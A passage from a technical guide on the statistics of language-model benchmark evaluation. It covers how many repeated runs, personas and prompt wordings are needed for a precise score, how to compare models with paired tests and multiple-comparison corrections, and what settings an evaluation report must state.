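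The evidence that two runs are enough is weak. The study takes its correct ranking from the same three runs it tests, so three runs agree with it by definition, and a fourth run might have changed it. The chart cited for the 83% shows only single runs next to the combined ranking. The number of inversions also depends on how close the models' scores are. Two models with nearly the same expected score can keep changing order after many runs, while a model 30 points ahead will lead in every run.

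In the same data, however, the models that differed significantly from the leading model were the same after one run as after three.

The study's precision figures are probably mistaken. The average standard error reportedly fell from 2.88 points with one run to 2.73 with three, a reduction of 5%. The study describes this as roughly following a 1/√R law, but that law predicts a 42% reduction. With an accuracy of about 60% and the study's average intraclass correlation of 0.68, a single run would have a fixed-test standard error of about 2.7 points. The reported values may therefore all be estimates for a single run that were not divided by √R, as they should be for an average of R runs.

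The reported flip rates are more useful for planning. GPT-4 models changed their answers on about 35% of the problems over three runs, and Grok-4 on about 10%. If every change was between right and wrong, the answer noise is 0.117 for the GPT-4 models and 0.033 for Grok-4. A half-width of one point on 105 problems would then take 43 runs for the GPT-4 models and 13 for Grok-4.

### Up to 30 runs for a reproducible score

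Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, asked how many repetitions make a score reproducible. They tested six models on two sets of questions about compass directions, one with 100 questions and the other with 5,760. They wanted the 95% prediction interval, the range where the average would probably fall if someone repeated the whole set of runs, to have a full width below one point.

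This requires about eight times as many runs as a confidence interval with a half-width of one point, because the half-width has to be half as large and a prediction interval also includes the random variation in the second set of runs. A 100-question test with an answer noise of 0.10 would need more than 300 runs.

Yet Blackwell and colleagues found that most models met the criterion within 30 runs. At temperature zero with a fixed seed, they rarely needed more than three. On the 100-question test, a model can usually meet the criterion in 30 runs only if its answer noise is below about 0.01. The models had to reply with only a direction, and many of the questions were simple, such as which way a person watching the sunset is facing. The recommendation of three runs therefore doesn't apply to a test with long written reasoning and many uncertain answers.

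Temperature zero can reduce the number of runs needed, but it can also change the error rate being measured. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on the longer test, switching from the default settings to temperature zero and a fixed seed raised accuracy from 55% to 59%, a gap that more runs under either setting would not have closed.

Blackwell and colleagues suggest adding runs until the interval is narrow enough. This rule works badly at the start because they calculate the interval from the run totals. If two runs of the 100-question test have the same score, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval has zero width. If the scores differ by one question, the interval is 18 points wide. With an answer noise of 0.01, two runs have the same total about 30% of the time, so an evaluator following the rule literally would often stop after two runs because the totals happened to match. Estimating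 the answer noise from the individual questions largely avoids this problem.

### Fifty runs, and why the curve never levels off

Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion (2026), in *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate photographs of lecture boards from 1 to 10. To decide how many ratings each photograph needed, they had the model rate one photograph 5,000 times and measured how much the average varied among samples of each size. The variation fell in proportion to 1/√R, where R is the number of ratings in a sample. They chose 50 runs because the curve looked nearly flat from about that point.

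The standard error is proportional to 1/√R, where R is the number of ratings, so quadrupling the ratings halves it, whether from 5 to 20 or from 500 to 2,000. The curve therefore has no natural stopping point. It looks flat after a while because each halving is a smaller absolute drop and takes more ratings. Where it seems to level off depends on the scale of the chart. If the chart had ended at 50 ratings, the curve would have seemed to flatten much earlier.

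In the published counts for the test photograph, Claude rated its readability 9 in 4,324 cases and 8 in 676, a standard deviation of 0.34. The standard error of the average is therefore 0.11 after 10 ratings, 0.05 after 50 and 0.02 after 200. Whether 0.05 is small enough depends on the use of the score. Hirschenberger and colleagues mainly used course averages, each covering about 47 photographs. If the ratings of every photograph varied as much as they did for this one, rating each photograph once would already have reduced the rating noise in a course average to 0.05.

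### Several thousand runs for a score near zero

Flandre, Daumas and Giabbanelli (2026) report the largest requirement in *On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling*. They had models join separate diagrams of causes and effects, such as the psychological and physical causes of obesity. In one of their three methods, the model looked for links by branching out from the concepts in one diagram to related concepts until it could match one in the other diagram. The share of true connections it found this way was usually close to zero. They ran each version of the prompt five times and used the resulting scores to calculate how many runs would give a 95% interval with a half-width of 5% of the average score. For DeepSeek V3.1, scores varied between runs in only 14 of 48 conditions, and the median requirement among those 14 was 7,684 runs.

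That number comes from a single successful run. If one of five runs scores above zero and the other four score zero, the standard deviation is √5 times the average, whatever the successful run scored. The formula then gives 5 × (1.96/0.05)², which rounds up to 7,684. One success in five runs is very weak evidence of how often the method succeeds, so the number is a poor basis for planning.

A relative target is also a problem on multiple-choice tests, because the number of runs depends on whether the target is a percentage of the error rate or of the accuracy, though both describe the same answers. Suppose a model has an error rate of 4.5% on GPQA Diamond and an answer noise of 0.02. A half-width of 5% of the error rate is 0.23 points and takes about 75 runs, while 5% of the accuracy is 4.8 points and takes only one. It is therefore safer to state the half-width in percentage points.

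### A score that should hold across personas

The calculations so far assume one fixed system message, which is right for a company that always uses the same message. But if a researcher wants to know how a model performs with professional personas in general, the personas tested are a sample, just as the questions are when estimating a population error rate.

Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the expected score between personas. If the evaluator picks K personas at random and does R runs with each, the average score on a fixed test has this variance:

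Variance = *τ*²/K + μ_w/(NKR)

More runs per persona reduce only the second term. Solving for the number of personas gives

K = 1.96²(*τ*² + μ_w/(NR))/*h*²

Suppose *τ* is one point, the answer noise is 0.05 and the test is GPQA Diamond. An evaluator who can afford 20 runs has these choices:

| Personas | Runs with each | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 5 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 2 | 0.9 points |
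| 20 | 1 | 0.8 points |

A new persona takes almost no effort to write, so it is usually best to use a different one for each run. An evaluator who ran one persona 20 times and ignored the differences between personas would report a half-width of 0.7 points, a third of the correct value.

The evaluator has to estimate *τ* from the same data. The simplest method is to average the scores for each persona, take the standard deviation of these averages and divide it by √K. This gives a standard error that includes both kinds of variation. With few personas, the multiplier of 1.96 is too small, and the correct value comes from the *t* distribution, which gives 3.18 for four personas, 2.26 for ten and 2.09 for twenty.

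On the Igbo culture test, the gains from ten personas with Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 8.1 to 12.8 points. Ten random draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations, so *τ* was around 1.5 points on this test. Even with no answer noise, it would take about nine such personas to estimate their average effect with a half-width of one point. The ten personas combined only five roles with two places, so they may differ less than personas in general.

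Averaging over personas does not reduce question noise. If the score is meant to apply to other questions too, its variance includes an additional term, σ_b²/N, which is usually the largest term on a test as short as GPQA Diamond.

### How many wordings

The same formula applies to different wordings of a prompt. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose finding the necessary number of wordings by experiment. The evaluator writes many versions of the prompt with the same meaning and runs a reference model on 100 of them. For each smaller number of versions, the evaluator draws subsets of that size and compares their averages with the average of all 100. The required number is the smallest at which a subset's average is reliably within one point of the full average and its estimate of the variance between versions is similarly accurate.

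Lior and colleagues tried this on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and a test with open answers. For the multiple-choice tests, they varied the instruction, the order of the options, their labels and the characters between them. The number of versions needed depended on both the model and the test. The small Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many as Llama-3.3-70B, so a cheap model may give a safe estimate of the number needed for an expensive one, but the study shows this for only one pair of related models.

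Their stated aim is to be within one point with 90% probability. The procedure is stricter, because it uses the 95th percentile of the absolute deviations, which corresponds to a 95% interval. The formula for K gives 16 versions if the standard deviation between versions is two points, and 35 if it is three.

Comparing subsets with the full set of 100 has the opposite effect. A subset of 50 contains half of the versions in the reference average, so its own average will be closer to the reference than to the average of all possible wordings. When the formula gives 35 versions, this procedure would give only about 26.

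The method also mixes the effect of wording with the effect of sampling. GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 1, so some of the differences between its scores would have appeared even with identical prompts. Epoch AI had the same problem when it tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with the same set-up varied by about as much. An evaluator needs at least two runs for some of the wordings to separate the two effects.

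Flandre and colleagues did repeat every prompt, and the share of variance that came from repeated runs differed greatly between their methods. When they asked a model directly for connections between two diagrams, repeated runs explained at most 4% of the variance, and the prompt's content and format explained the rest. With the method that scored near zero, repeated runs explained 54% to 96%. Repeating each prompt without limit would reduce the standard deviation of its score by at most 2% with the direct method, and by 80% where repeated runs explained 96% of the variance.

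The first result may understate the randomness. With the direct method, 99.8% of the pairs of repeated outputs contained exactly the same connections, which is surprisingly consistent for a long free-form answer, and stored replies could produce the same pattern. The prompts also varied more than different wordings of one instruction would, since some included examples or explanations. Neither this study nor that of Lior and colleagues varied personas, so their numbers can't replace a pilot with several personas.

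### How many runs evaluators use

Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and eight times on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems. It uses each provider's default temperature and an empty system message, so its runs don't measure variation between personas. To save money, it used only four runs per provider when it compared companies that host the same models. Liquid AI, a model developer, asks a model each GPQA Diamond question five times at a temperature of 0.6, without a fixed seed.

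Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses one to five runs, depending on the test, and only one for multiple-choice tests. The half-widths in the table assume an answer noise of 0.10 and a fixed test. Real values will differ, especially for tests with open answers or tasks.

| Evaluator | Test | Questions or tasks | Runs | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | GPQA Diamond | 198 | 16 | 1.1 points |
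| Liquid AI | GPQA Diamond | 198 | 5 | 2.0 points |
| Artificial Analysis | Global-MMLU-Lite (multiple choice) | about 6,000 | 1 | 0.8 points |
| Artificial Analysis | MMMU Pro (multiple choice, with images) | 1,730 | 1 | 1.5 points |
| Artificial Analysis | HLE-Diamond (open answers) | 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 points |
| Artificial Analysis | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks) | 66 | 3 | 4.4 points |
| Artificial Analysis | CritPt v2, hard subset (science problems) | 40 | 5 | 4.4 points |

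Artificial Analysis repeats most of its short tests, but not often enough to make them as precise as the long ones. A single run of a long test can also be too little to measure one part of it precisely. Global-MMLU-Lite has about 400 questions per language, so the half-width for one language is 3.1 points, compared with 0.8 for the whole test.

Epoch AI's results show that 16 runs do little to make an estimate of the population error rate more precise. Epoch AI measured an accuracy of 51.3% for Mistral Large on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 2.7 points. A single run would have had a standard error of about 3.6 points. If Epoch AI used its usual 16 runs, these figures imply an answer noise of about 0.11 and a fixed-test standard error of 0.6 points. Six more runs would reduce the fixed-test half-width to one point, but the population standard error would stay at about 2.6 points no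 matter how many runs were added.

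## When two reported accuracies can be compared

Suppose one model scores 70% on GPQA Diamond in one report and another model scores 74% in a second report. Chance affects both scores, and the evaluators may have used different settings. The 4-point gap is evidence of a difference between the models only if the settings match and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The most precise way to check whether chance explains the gap is a paired comparison, which subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question before averaging.

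### Comparing question by question

Let A and B be two models, or one model with two personas or two temperatures. On question *i*, their success probabilities differ by *d_i* = *p_Ai* − *p_Bi*. If σ_d² is the variance of *d_i* between questions, and A and B each do R runs on the same N questions, the measured difference in accuracy has this variance:

Variance of the difference (population) = (σ_d² + (μ_A + μ_B)/R)/N

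The answer noises μ_A and μ_B add up because luck in A's answers is independent of luck in B's. If only these N questions matter, σ_d² drops out:

Variance of the difference (fixed test) = (μ_A + μ_B)/(NR)

Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. The variance σ_d² equals σ_A² + σ_B² − 2Cov(*p_A*, *p_B*), where σ_A² and σ_B² are the question noise for A and B. The covariance is zero if A and B answer separate random sets of questions. If they answer the same questions, an unusually hard question lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels in the difference.

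In the earlier 200-question example, the question noise was 0.15 and the answer noise was 0.06. If the success probabilities of two such models have a correlation of 0.8, σ_d² is 0.30 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06. The table shows the smallest measured gap that is significant at the 5% level, which is 1.96 standard errors.

| Runs with each model | Population, unpaired | Population, paired | Fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
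| 1 | 9.0 points | 5.9 points | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 3.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Unlimited | 7.6 points | 3.4 points | 0 points |

With one run each, the calculation needs only two counts. Suppose A is right and B wrong on 25 of 198 questions, and B is right and A wrong on 10. A leads by 15 questions, or 7.6 points. The standard error of that lead is about √(25 + 10), which is 5.9 questions or 3.0 points, so the lead is 2.5 standard errors. Someone who knew only the totals, say 139 and 124 right answers, would calculate a standard error of 4.7 points and a lead of 1.6 standard errors.

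### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Readers often check whether two confidence intervals overlap, and Hariri and colleagues recommend declaring a difference only when they don't. This rule is stricter than a test at the 5% level. If two independent scores each have a standard error of *s*, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap between the scores exceeds 3.92*s*. But the difference between the scores has a standard error of 1.41*s*, so a gap of 2.77*s* is already significant. Requiring separate intervals amounts to a significance level of about 0.6%.

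Wang shows how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, for models with about 50% accuracy. The first row below is calculated from the same standard error, and the other rows are Wang's figures.

| Method | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Separate 95% intervals must not overlap | 15 points |
| Unpaired test, one run each | 11 points |
| Unpaired test, many runs averaged | 8 points |
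| Paired test, one run each | 8 points |
| Paired test, many runs averaged | 2 to 4 points |

The gain from pairing can be even larger for two versions of one model. Wang used 500 software tasks to compare two training methods that started from the same model. The comparison showed no meaningful difference in an unpaired analysis. With pairing, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging the results of five successive training stages raised it to 3.5. Two personas on one model should also have highly correlated success probabilities, so pairing should work well for them too.

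Overlapping intervals are also poor evidence that two models are equally good. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) treats two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. But an interval can be wide because the evaluator collected little data. A model that gets 10 of 20 questions right has an interval from 30% to 70%, so under this rule it would be equivalent to a model precisely measured at 65%. A better method is to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, such as those below one percentage point, and to claim equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference lies within that range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must come from noise or a fault in the procedure.

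### How many runs it takes to compare two personas

Before comparing two personas, an evaluator should calculate the power of the test, which is the chance of a significant result if there really is a difference of a given size. For a true difference of δ, 80% power and a 5% significance level, the number of runs with each persona on a fixed test is

R = (1.96 + 0.84)²(μ_A + μ_B)/(Nδ²)

The 0.84 is how many standard errors the expected difference must be above the significance threshold for the measured difference to pass it 80% of the time. If both personas have an answer noise of 0.10, detecting a two-point difference in accuracy on GPQA Diamond takes 7.85 × 0.20/(198 × 0.0004) = 19.8 runs with each persona, which rounds up to 20. The table also uses an answer noise of 0.10.

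| True difference | 198 questions | 1,000 questions | 12,032 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 points | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 point | 80 | 16 | 2 |
| 0.5 points | 318 | 63 | 6 |

A single run with each persona will rarely detect a true two-point difference on GPQA Diamond, because the measured gap must reach 6.2 points to be significant, which happens only about 10% of the time. Any significant result will exaggerate the difference at least threefold, and about one in twenty significant results will favour the worse persona.

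More questions are needed if the claim is about questions in general. Suppose the persona's effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even unlimited runs on 198 questions can detect only differences of about 3.0 points or more with 80% power. Detecting a difference of two points would take at least 442 questions with unlimited runs, or about 640 with 20 runs per persona.

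Miller gives the general formula for this case. In his example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The example contains a small arithmetic error. Its assumptions give σ_d² = 1/12, not 1/9, so the figures should be about 12.9 and 6.8 points.

With enough runs on a fixed test, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant, so the evaluator still has to judge whether a gap of, say, 0.2 percentage points matters.

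### Published scores without question-level results

Most published scores come without per-question results, so readers can't do a paired comparison. They can still estimate the standard error of the difference as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). This estimate is usually too large when both models took the same test, because it ignores the correlation between their results.

Wang offers a rule of thumb based on measurements of more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score, √(*e*(1 − *e*)/N), where *e* is the error rate. In the beta model of question difficulty described earlier, answer noise is half of *e*(1 − *e*). If the same questions are hard for two similar models, σ_d² is close to zero and their answer noises add up to *e*(1 − *e*).

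For an accuracy of 70% on GPQA Diamond, the rule gives a standard error of 3.3 points. The gap between 70% and 74% is only 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

The rule has several limits:

- Near the guessing rate on tests such as MMLU, models' results are almost independent, and the true standard error is up to 1.4 times higher.
- At low temperatures, the rule can fail for models that reason in writing.
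- If one system reuses another's answers and only filters them, the difference between their scores is less noisy than the rule predicts.
- The rule does not cover averages of many runs, which have less noise. A reader who wants to compare two 16-run averages needs to know the answer noise and σ_d².

Wang also treats all questions as independent, so the rule can underestimate the standard error for a test with many questions about the same passage.

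### Why 94% against 95% is hard to interpret

On 198 questions, accuracies of 94% and 95% correspond to 12 and 10 wrong answers, so the one-point gain removes a sixth of the errors. Someone who uses the model for thousands of similar questions would notice a reduction of that size if it were not due to chance. At 50% accuracy, a one-point gain removes only a fiftieth of the errors.

But two questions are very weak evidence of such a reduction. Suppose the higher-scoring model gets every question right that the other does, plus two more. If the models were equally good, each of those two questions would be equally likely to favour either model, so both would favour the same one half the time. With a single run of each model, even if every question on which they differ favours the same model, there must be at least six such questions to give a p-value below 0.05 (2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.03). Six questions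 are 3.0 points on this test.

More runs can show whether the difference on these 198 questions is real. With an answer noise of 0.02, detecting a difference of one percentage point with 80% power takes about 16 runs of each model.

Errors in the answer key matter more at high scores. If two models are marked wrong on twelve and ten questions, but the key is wrong on four questions that both models lost, they actually made eight and six errors. The better model then made a quarter fewer errors, rather than the sixth fewer that the reported scores imply.

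### Comparing many personas, temperatures or models

A 5% significance level allows one false alarm in twenty tests. In 36 independent tests with no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84%. The search for the best of many personas, described earlier, has the same problem.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The evaluator sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If four comparisons have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.040, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two comparisons are significant. The third p-value is above its threshold, so neither the third nor the fourth comparison counts as significant, even though the fourth p-value is below 0.05.

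The correction makes small effects harder to detect. Detecting a two-point effect on GPQA Diamond takes 20 runs per setting for a single planned comparison. Under the strictest threshold, it takes 34 runs per setting when the evaluator compares ten personas with a control, and about 50 with 162 personas.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for such tests, applied Holm's correction to the 36 pairs formed by nine models' published MMLU scores. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant (adjusted p = 0.065 for each): 1.3 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, 1.0 between Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B, and 0.8 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

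This probably understates how well MMLU separates the models. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so he had to treat the models' results as unpaired, and he notes that a paired test could only reduce the number of unresolved gaps. Under Wang's rule, each of the three gaps would be more than three standard errors and would remain significant after the correction. But the published table doesn't show whether all nine scores came from the same test procedure, and a difference in procedure could easily produce a one-point gap.

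Joint resampling can be less strict than Holm's correction because it accounts for the correlation between comparisons. If ten personas share one control, for example, an unlucky control run makes all ten look good. The evaluator bootstraps whole questions, keeping each question's answers under all settings together, and records the largest change in any measured difference in each draw. The spread of these largest changes across draws determines how wide the intervals must be to hold for all comparisons at once. The evaluator can also use the same draws to assess rankings, as in the coding study by Zhou and colleagues, where most neighbouring ranks remained unresolved.

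Temperatures have a natural order, so testing for one trend is often better than comparing every pair. Comparing eleven temperatures in pairs takes 55 tests, but a single slope can capture a steady rise in the error rate.

### Mixed-effects models

Mixed-effects models estimate all the differences together. A simple version for several personas is

log(*p_ij*/(1 − *p_ij*)) = α + β_j + u_i + v_ij

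Here *p_ij* is the chance of a correct answer to question *i* with persona *j*, α is the average level, β_j is the persona's overall effect, u_i reflects how easy the question is, and v_ij is the persona's additional effect on that question. Leaving out v_ij means assuming that a persona has the same effect on every question. If its effect varies, the model's intervals will be too narrow to generalize beyond the questions tested.

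Such a model can treat the persona effects as draws from a common distribution. It then pulls extreme estimates towards the average, most strongly when the data are noisy. This is called partial pooling, and it reduces the apparent lead of a persona that scored well by chance. It also makes false alarms less likely, but unlike Holm's correction, it doesn't guarantee that the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. Luettgau and colleagues, whose HiBayES package fits these models, argue that a joint fit makes corrections for multiple tests unnecessary, but a joint fit that estimates every persona separately doesn't protect against false alarms.

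Luettgau and colleagues' first example shows that their method adds little when there is plenty of data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and their statistical model estimated its accuracy at 47% (95% interval 44% to 49%) on coding and 84% (83% to 85%) on reasoning. Multiplying the ordinary standard errors by 1.96 gives almost the same intervals. Luettgau and colleagues describe the ordinary standard errors as misleadingly narrow, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval.

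Accounting for grouping helps more when there is little data or there are several levels of grouping. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that ignoring the grouping can produce false differences between models. On a test of multi-step tasks, the estimated effect of reasoning was a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data with a hierarchical model as with a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. This stability doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because strong prior assumptions also make estimates stable.

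NIST fitted mixed-effects models to the results of 22 language models on GPQA Diamond and two other tests. This gave narrower intervals for accuracy on the population of questions than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in accuracy on the fixed test but not on the population.

Repeated answers can vary more than they would if each were an independent draw with a fixed success probability. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found this extra variation on a mathematics contest and a test of tool use, and adding a parameter for it made their model fit markedly better. An evaluator who assumes there is no extra variation will find too many significant differences.

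### Seventeen prompts on 33 thermodynamics questions

In *From Canonical to Complex*, Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of the prompt from random variation between runs. They wrote 50 four-option questions on thermodynamics and gave the 33 without diagrams to GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7. They ran each of 17 prompts three times. The prompts included bare instructions, several kinds of step-by-step reasoning, emotional appeals and a persona.

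Three runs give a poor estimate of one prompt's noise, so the researchers subtracted each prompt's average from its three scores and pooled all 51 deviations. The standard deviation was 5 points, so a three-run average has a standard error of about 3 points. The prompts' average accuracies ranged from 36% to 54%, and the researchers concluded that the choice of prompt does affect accuracy.

They are probably right, but much of the 18-point range could be luck. If all 17 prompts were equally good, the best and worst averages would still typically differ by about 10 points. The noise may also be about 6 points rather than 5, if the researchers didn't correct for scores lying closer to their own three-run average than to the true mean. Luck alone would then produce a range of about 13 points. As a rough estimate, half to two-thirds of the best prompt's lead over the average prompt would remain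 in new runs.

The difference between two prompts has a standard error of about 4 points, so a single comparison planned in advance needs a gap of 8 points to be statistically significant. Comparing all 136 pairs of the 17 prompts raises the requirement to about 15 points at the first step of Holm's correction, and only prompts near opposite ends of the ranking differ by that much. The persona prompt was in the better group, but so was one of the bare instructions, so the study gives no reason to prefer the persona.

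In a second experiment, Geißler and colleagues made the questions harder to read and ran each version ten times. Moderately unclear wording lowered accuracy from 52% to 40%, a drop of almost six standard errors. Very unclear wording gave 43%, and the 3-point difference between the two unclear versions could easily be due to chance. Detecting a two-point difference on these 33 questions would take about 100 runs per version.

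The researchers also compared 19 models and suggested that gaps of 10 points or more were unlikely to be due to sampling alone. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7 points, and two equally accurate models would differ by 10 points or more about 16% of the time.

### Differences that more runs do not remove

The thermodynamics study ran its prompt experiments through OpenAI's programming interface but tested the other models through web and command-line interfaces. Those interfaces may add their own system messages or settings, and repeating the test would not remove any effect these have on accuracy.

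More runs can make the problem worse. Suppose two models are equally good, but a difference in settings gives one of them a 3-point advantage on GPQA Diamond. After one run each, the gap would usually not be significant. After 20 runs each, with an answer noise of 0.10, the gap would be more than four standard errors, and the evaluator would wrongly be confident that one model is better.

Shifts of this size are common, as the earlier results for system messages and inference frameworks show. Evaluators can fix some mismatches without new runs if they saved the full replies.

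| What differs | How to make the scores comparable |
|---|---|
| System message or persona | Run one model again with the other's message |
| Temperature | Run one model again at the other's temperature |
| Token limit | Cut the longer replies at the lower limit and score them again, or do new runs |
| Answer parser | Score all saved replies with the same parser |
| Question set | Use only the questions that both models answered |
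| Provider or software | Run both models with the same set-up where possible |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators always score all models in the same way, but allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. The evaluator is then comparing models together with their settings, and the comparison is fair only if the evaluator put similar effort into tuning each model's setup.

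The network's guidance also recommends tuning on separate questions and, as a rule of thumb, keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave only 40 to 60 questions. With 50 questions and an answer noise of 0.10, detecting a two-point difference would take 79 runs per model, so it makes more sense to tune on a different test.

### What a report has to state

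Few published results contain enough information for a comparison. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, test and scoring measure. The temperature was missing for 93.9% of the combinations and the token limit for 95.6%. For 180 pairs of model and test, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. For these pairs, the developers stated none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators stated 16.6% of them on average.

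The collection also contained 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of these (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Reuel and colleagues note that this threshold ignores sampling variation. On GPQA Diamond with an answer noise of 0.10, two single runs of the same model differ by more than 5 points about 12% of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce some of these disagreements, but probably not 94 out of 181 unless most of the tests were very short.

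The table lists what readers need, with an invented result as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Test | GPQA Diamond, all 198 questions, options shuffled in each run |
| Model | Exact version, provider, date of the runs; for open models also the software and number format |
| Input | Full text of the system message, including any persona, and of the user prompt |
| Generation | Temperature 1, no top-p limit, medium reasoning effort, limit of 32,000 tokens |
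| Scoring | Extraction rule; 0.4% of answers unparsed and counted as wrong; failed calls repeated |
| Runs | 10 runs, mean of all answers |
| Result | Error rate 30.0%, answer noise 0.06 |
| Uncertainty | Standard error 0.6 points for these questions, 2.8 points for the population |
| Search | Four personas tried on other questions, best one used here |

A report should include the system message even when it is empty. A report that compares models should also give the difference in accuracy between each pair, the standard error of that difference, and the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions, as Miller recommends.

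The most useful addition to a reported accuracy is a file with the number of correct answers to each question. For GPQA Diamond, the file needs only 198 rows, and it can identify questions by number to keep the test private. Anyone who later tests another model with the same settings can then make a paired comparison without rerunning the first.
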